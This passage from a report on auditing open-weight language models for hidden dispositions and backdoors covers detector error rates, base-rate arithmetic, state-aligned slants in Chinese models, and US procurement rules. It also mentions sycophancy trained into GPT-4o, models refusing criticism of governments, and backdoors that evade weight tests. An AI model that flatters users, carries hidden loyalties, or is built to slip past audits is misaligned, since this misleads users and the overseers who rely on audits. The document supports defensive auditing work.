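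| Training caused it | The trait appears in the bare weights and is absent from the true base model | A system prompt, a filter, or the wrong base model |
| Someone intended it | Training records, an admission, or several kinds of indirect evidence that agree | Skewed data, a side effect of a reward, or inheritance from another model |

An auditor can't determine what counts as harm from measurements alone. Qwen's heavier use of emoji is a real difference, but it misleads nobody. The auditor should state who could be harmed and how, so that readers who disagree with that judgment can still use the measurements.

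Everything in a model's weights came from training, so a claim that training produced a trait is useful only if it names the stage. If the base model lacks the trait under the same conditions, the later fine-tuning added it. This doesn't show that anyone intended the trait. For example, OpenAI unintentionally trained GPT-4o to flatter its users.

An auditor can be useful without establishing the last claim. Someone choosing a model for a medical helpline needs to know whether it misleads patients, whatever the reason.

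### What one alarm is worth

Bulut's test on weight summaries caught 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean ones. Suppose that someone has tampered with 1 in 100 published models (nobody knows the real share). Among 10,000 models, the test would flag 85 of the 100 tampered ones and about 218 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 85 of the 303 alarms would be right, or 28%:

P(tampered | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.85) / (0.01 × 0.85 + 0.99 × 0.022) ≈ 0.28

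Suppose the auditor runs a second test of the same quality on the 303 flagged models, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. It would flag about 72 of the 85 tampered models and 5 of the 218 clean ones, so about 94% of the models flagged by both tests would be tampered with. However, requiring both tests to flag a model would catch only 72% of all tampered models, compared with 85% for one test.

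The result depends heavily on how common tampering is.

| Share of models tampered with | Right after one alarm | Right after two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 60% |

An auditor with a specific reason for suspicion, such as a tip from a former employee, can justify starting with a higher probability that the model has an implanted disposition than an auditor screening models at random.

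The error rates are uncertain too. The 2.2% false alarm rate comes from 7 false alarms among 320 models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1% to 4.5%. If 1 in 100 models has a backdoor, the share of single alarms that are correct falls from 44% to 16% across that range. The test was designed for one kind of backdoor in a very small model, so applying its rates to a commercial chat model would require measuring them again.

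### When two tests amount to one

The 94% figure assumes that a clean model falsely flagged by one test is no more likely than other clean models to be falsely flagged by the second. This assumption often fails when the tests share a component. If an auditor uses the wrong base model, the weight and activation differences will both include changes unrelated to the fine-tuning, and both tests may flag a clean model. If a judge model mislabels fluent Chinese answers as propaganda, it will do so whether the answers were to matched questions or to an investigator agent.

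Even partial overlap in the causes of false alarms makes failing both tests much weaker evidence of tampering. Suppose that half of each test's false alarms have a shared cause, so that 1.1% of clean models always trigger both. About 110 of the 9,900 clean models would then fail both tests, alongside the 72 tampered ones, so only 40% of the models that failed both would be tampered.

The best way to check whether two tests make independent errors is to run both on the same clean models. If the errors were independent, both tests would wrongly flag the same model about once in every 2,000 clean models. An auditor with 320 clean models should expect no double false alarms, so three would be strong evidence that the errors share a cause. Finding none would be little evidence of independence, because 320 models are too few. Choosing tests with little in common from the start is safer. For example,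 one test could compare the model's weights with the base model's, and the other could have people score its answers to matched questions against those of another developer's model.

### Benchmarks with no clean models

Some published success rates can't be used in these calculations. AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) accepted any correct guess out of ten, and every target model had a hidden behaviour. Its results therefore provide a counterpart to the 85% detection rate but not to the 2.2% false-positive rate.

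The same agent would still have to name ten hidden behaviours if it were given an untouched Llama. If each list counted as an alarm, the false positive rate would be 100%, and an alarm would not change the probability of tampering. To measure a useful false positive rate, researchers would have to let the agent answer "nothing found" and mix in clean models without telling it which they were. Some of the clean models should be harmless fine-tunes, since an agent might otherwise learn to flag any altered model.

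### China's content rules as evidence of intent

Outsiders seldom see direct evidence of intent, such as a training set full of slanted examples and the instructions for writing them. An auditor usually has to weigh indirect evidence, starting with whether anyone had a reason to train the trait, and for Chinese developers such a reason is unusually well documented.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit them from producing content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it and correct the problem, for instance by training the model further. Services able to shape public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator. CEIAS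 reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

The Measures do not apply to models that nobody offers to the mainland public, so a company could legally publish uncensored weights for foreign users. But if it also ran the model in a Chinese chatbot, it would have to maintain two versions.

A Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025 gives developers a reason to put the restrictions in the weights. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks, one of which covers endangering national security and harming the national image. The threshold applies to the model's own output before any other processing, so developers can't meet it by adding a filter to the chatbot. The standard suggests fine-tuning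 on labelled safety data and on a bank of test questions.

The standard also limits refusals. Under it, a model should refuse only obviously extreme questions and those that clearly invite illegal content. Developers should test the model on at least 500 questions that it must not refuse, including some about China's political system, image and history. A developer who has to avoid both refusals and forbidden answers has an incentive to train the model to give the official position. That fits the behavior Ozerov found in most recent Chinese models, but it doesn't prove that the standard caused that behavior.

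Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so neither can plausibly be unaware of it. However, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are. The standard also can't explain slants in models released before it existed.

### Skewed data as an innocent explanation

A legal duty shows that a developer had a motive, but not that it deliberately trained the model to give a particular answer, because a model can pick up a government's views without anyone at the company intending it.

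Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced how this happens. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages shared with state-scripted news or with articles from a government-linked app. They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would have left most of this material in the dataset.

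The team then trained Llama 2 13B further on scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect.

American models show the same pattern. A later audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries, described by Good Authority, found that the model's answers in a country's own language favoured those in power more when the country's media were less free. Fortune (2026) reports a related finding from Meta's Oversight Board that models from four American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were more than twice as likely to refuse to write criticism of a government if it restricts political speech. Both results could have arisen without any developer intending to help those governments.

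Pan and Xu tried to separate regulation from the alternatives in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others at most 2.8%. Three further results count against skewed data as the whole explanation:

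- Each model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models.
- The gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions about China.
- ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused far less often than the other three.

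The ChatGLM result is the weakest of these because it comes from one model by one company. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. Still, their results fit well with those of Lim and Röttger, who found that language affected the tone of answers about China more than the developer's nationality did. Chinese web text plausibly accounts for much of the warm tone, and developers' own training for most of the refusals.

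The two explanations also overlap, because a developer who follows the Chinese standard skews the data on purpose. The standard bars developers from using any source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content, a category that includes the political risks.

### Other evidence about intent

Comparing related checkpoints can help locate the cause of a slant. If the pretrained version of a model already continues neutral text with official positions, the pretraining data is the most likely source. If the slant appears only in the chat version, the developer's later training added it. That makes intent more likely, but later training can also have unintended effects, such as the goblin references in OpenAI's models.

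Inheritance is a particular risk when the suspect model comes from a small developer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that DeepSeek-R1's censorship-like behaviour persists across languages and passes to models distilled from it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of the new fine-tuned or derivative models published on Hugging Face in September 2025 were Chinese or derived from Chinese models.

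A very specific trait is harder to explain as an accident. Ordinary web text is unlikely to teach a model to favour one minor politician only when the user holds certain extreme views. Specific wording is much weaker evidence of intent. When Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them correctly, so an official slogan in an answer may just be memorised text.

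Published policies affect whether a trait counts as concealed. If a model card explains that the developer trained the model to follow Chinese content law, the slant is intentional but disclosed. The law is public, but a user in Brazil who downloads the weights may not know that it shaped them. An auditor should describe these facts rather than label the case a secret loyalty or full disclosure.

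Training records could settle many of these questions, and Chinese providers probably have them. The Interim Measures require providers to explain their training data and labelling rules to inspectors on request, and the standard recommends storing safety-labelled data separately. An outside auditor has no right to see any of this but can ask for these specific items.

Suppose a Chinese open-weight model refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests in every language, but its pretrained version does discuss them. The auditor could fairly conclude that the developer probably trained in the refusal and had a legal reason to do so. If the model is only warmer towards China when answering in Chinese, and American models are too, the auditor should make no claim about intent.

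### What the report should state

The report should include what a reader needs to repeat the audit on the same files: the hash of every file, the base model and how the auditor confirmed it, the chat template and system prompt, the methods and their settings, and the reference models. It should give each test's false positive rate and the kind of model it was measured on, or state that nobody has measured it. It should also list every test the auditor ran, including those that found nothing, because readers can't judge an alarm without knowing how many tests there were.

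The conclusion should go no further than the evidence. A suitable one might read: "The model favoured the government's position in 25% of 1,200 answers, compared with 20% for its base model, a difference of 5 points (95% interval 1.7 to 8.3). The fine-tuning added this difference. The audit found no evidence about whether anyone intended it." (The interval assumes independent answers.)

The list of what the auditor did not test matters just as much. An audit in English and Chinese provides little evidence about how the model behaves in Arabic, and one that used short questions may have missed a trait that builds up over a long conversation.

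### The developer's reply

It is fair to send the developer the findings before publication, with enough prompts and answers to reproduce them. The auditor should record the hashes first, in case the developer uploads a corrected version. Questions the developer could answer from its records are more useful than a general request for comment. For example, the auditor could ask whether the pretrained checkpoint shows the same behaviour, or which dataset covered the topic.

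A developer's admission is strong evidence of intent, but a denial is weak evidence against it, since honest and dishonest developers would both deny the charge. If the reply offers an explanation that can be checked, the auditor should run a new test. For example, if the developer blames the base model, the auditor can ask that model the same questions. The published report should include the reply and the result of any such check. A deadline for replies keeps a developer from delaying publication indefinitely by not responding.

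### What a clean result means

With the error rates used earlier, a clean result lowers the probability of tampering from 1% to about 0.15%, but only for the kinds of tampering the test can detect. Bulut's test found none of the 12 backdoors that changed a single character in an address, so a clean result leaves the probability of that kind of backdoor at about 1%. A clean result also leaves the probability about the same for a trait whose developer prepared well enough to defeat the test.

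A report that finds nothing should name the traits it covers and the weakest form of each that the tests would have detected. For example, it could state "no sign of favouritism towards the 40 companies tested, at rates above 1 answer in 100". No existing method can support the broader claim "no hidden dispositions". The result also applies only to the files with the listed hashes, and it becomes less reassuring as better methods appear.

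### Who carries out such audits

No single profession does this work yet. CAISI tests models for the US government, and the UK AI Security Institute has studied how well auditors can detect hidden underperformance. Companies such as Vals AI and Aleph Alpha have published measurements of political slant, as have university researchers and Meta's Oversight Board. Most of these groups chose in advance which trait to look for. Open-ended searches for traits that nobody has named are still done mainly by research teams testing their own methods.

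*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out a more formal system for leading AI companies, with graded assurance levels and independent auditors. It also covers the risks of companies paying for their own audits. Auditors of open weights can avoid that conflict of interest because they don't need the developer's permission, but someone else then has to fund the work.

### US purchasing rules

Government buyers could create steady demand for audits. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires US federal agencies to put two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into their contracts for language models. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see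 them. A judgment encoded this way is close to an implanted disposition, and proving a breach would require evidence of intent.

But the memo does not require an independent audit. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the vendor's own bias tests and for details of any training abroad or changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. A truthful answer about those changes would be very useful for a Chinese model. But the agency would be relying on the vendor's word, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that CAISI found many leading models performed differently in independent tests than their developers had reported.

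Under the memo, agencies should, where practicable, avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights. Without the weights, auditors couldn't use most methods that look inside a model, but the weights of open-weight models are already available. The contract requirements don't apply to models that an agency acquires under a free, open-source licence. Agencies should instead carry out "due diligence" before using those models. The memo doesn't specify how, but auditing the downloaded weights would be reasonable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it.

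Agencies have since turned the principles into purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, adopted a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version drops the ban on embedding ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias.

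The GSA clause also lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". This is the closest any of these rules comes to an audit, but the clause doesn't require the government to run the tests. Such tests would probably detect a broad slant but miss a narrow loyalty.

GSA's AI contract clause treats open-weight models less favourably than fully open ones. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, a model counts as fully open only if its training code and data are also available for inspection. Contractors need not pass the clause's requirements on foreign origin and control down to suppliers of fully open models, but Wiley notes that this exception does not cover models with only public weights. The distinction makes sense for hidden dispositions, since auditors have done much better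 when they could read the training data. GSA still has to put the clause through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment.
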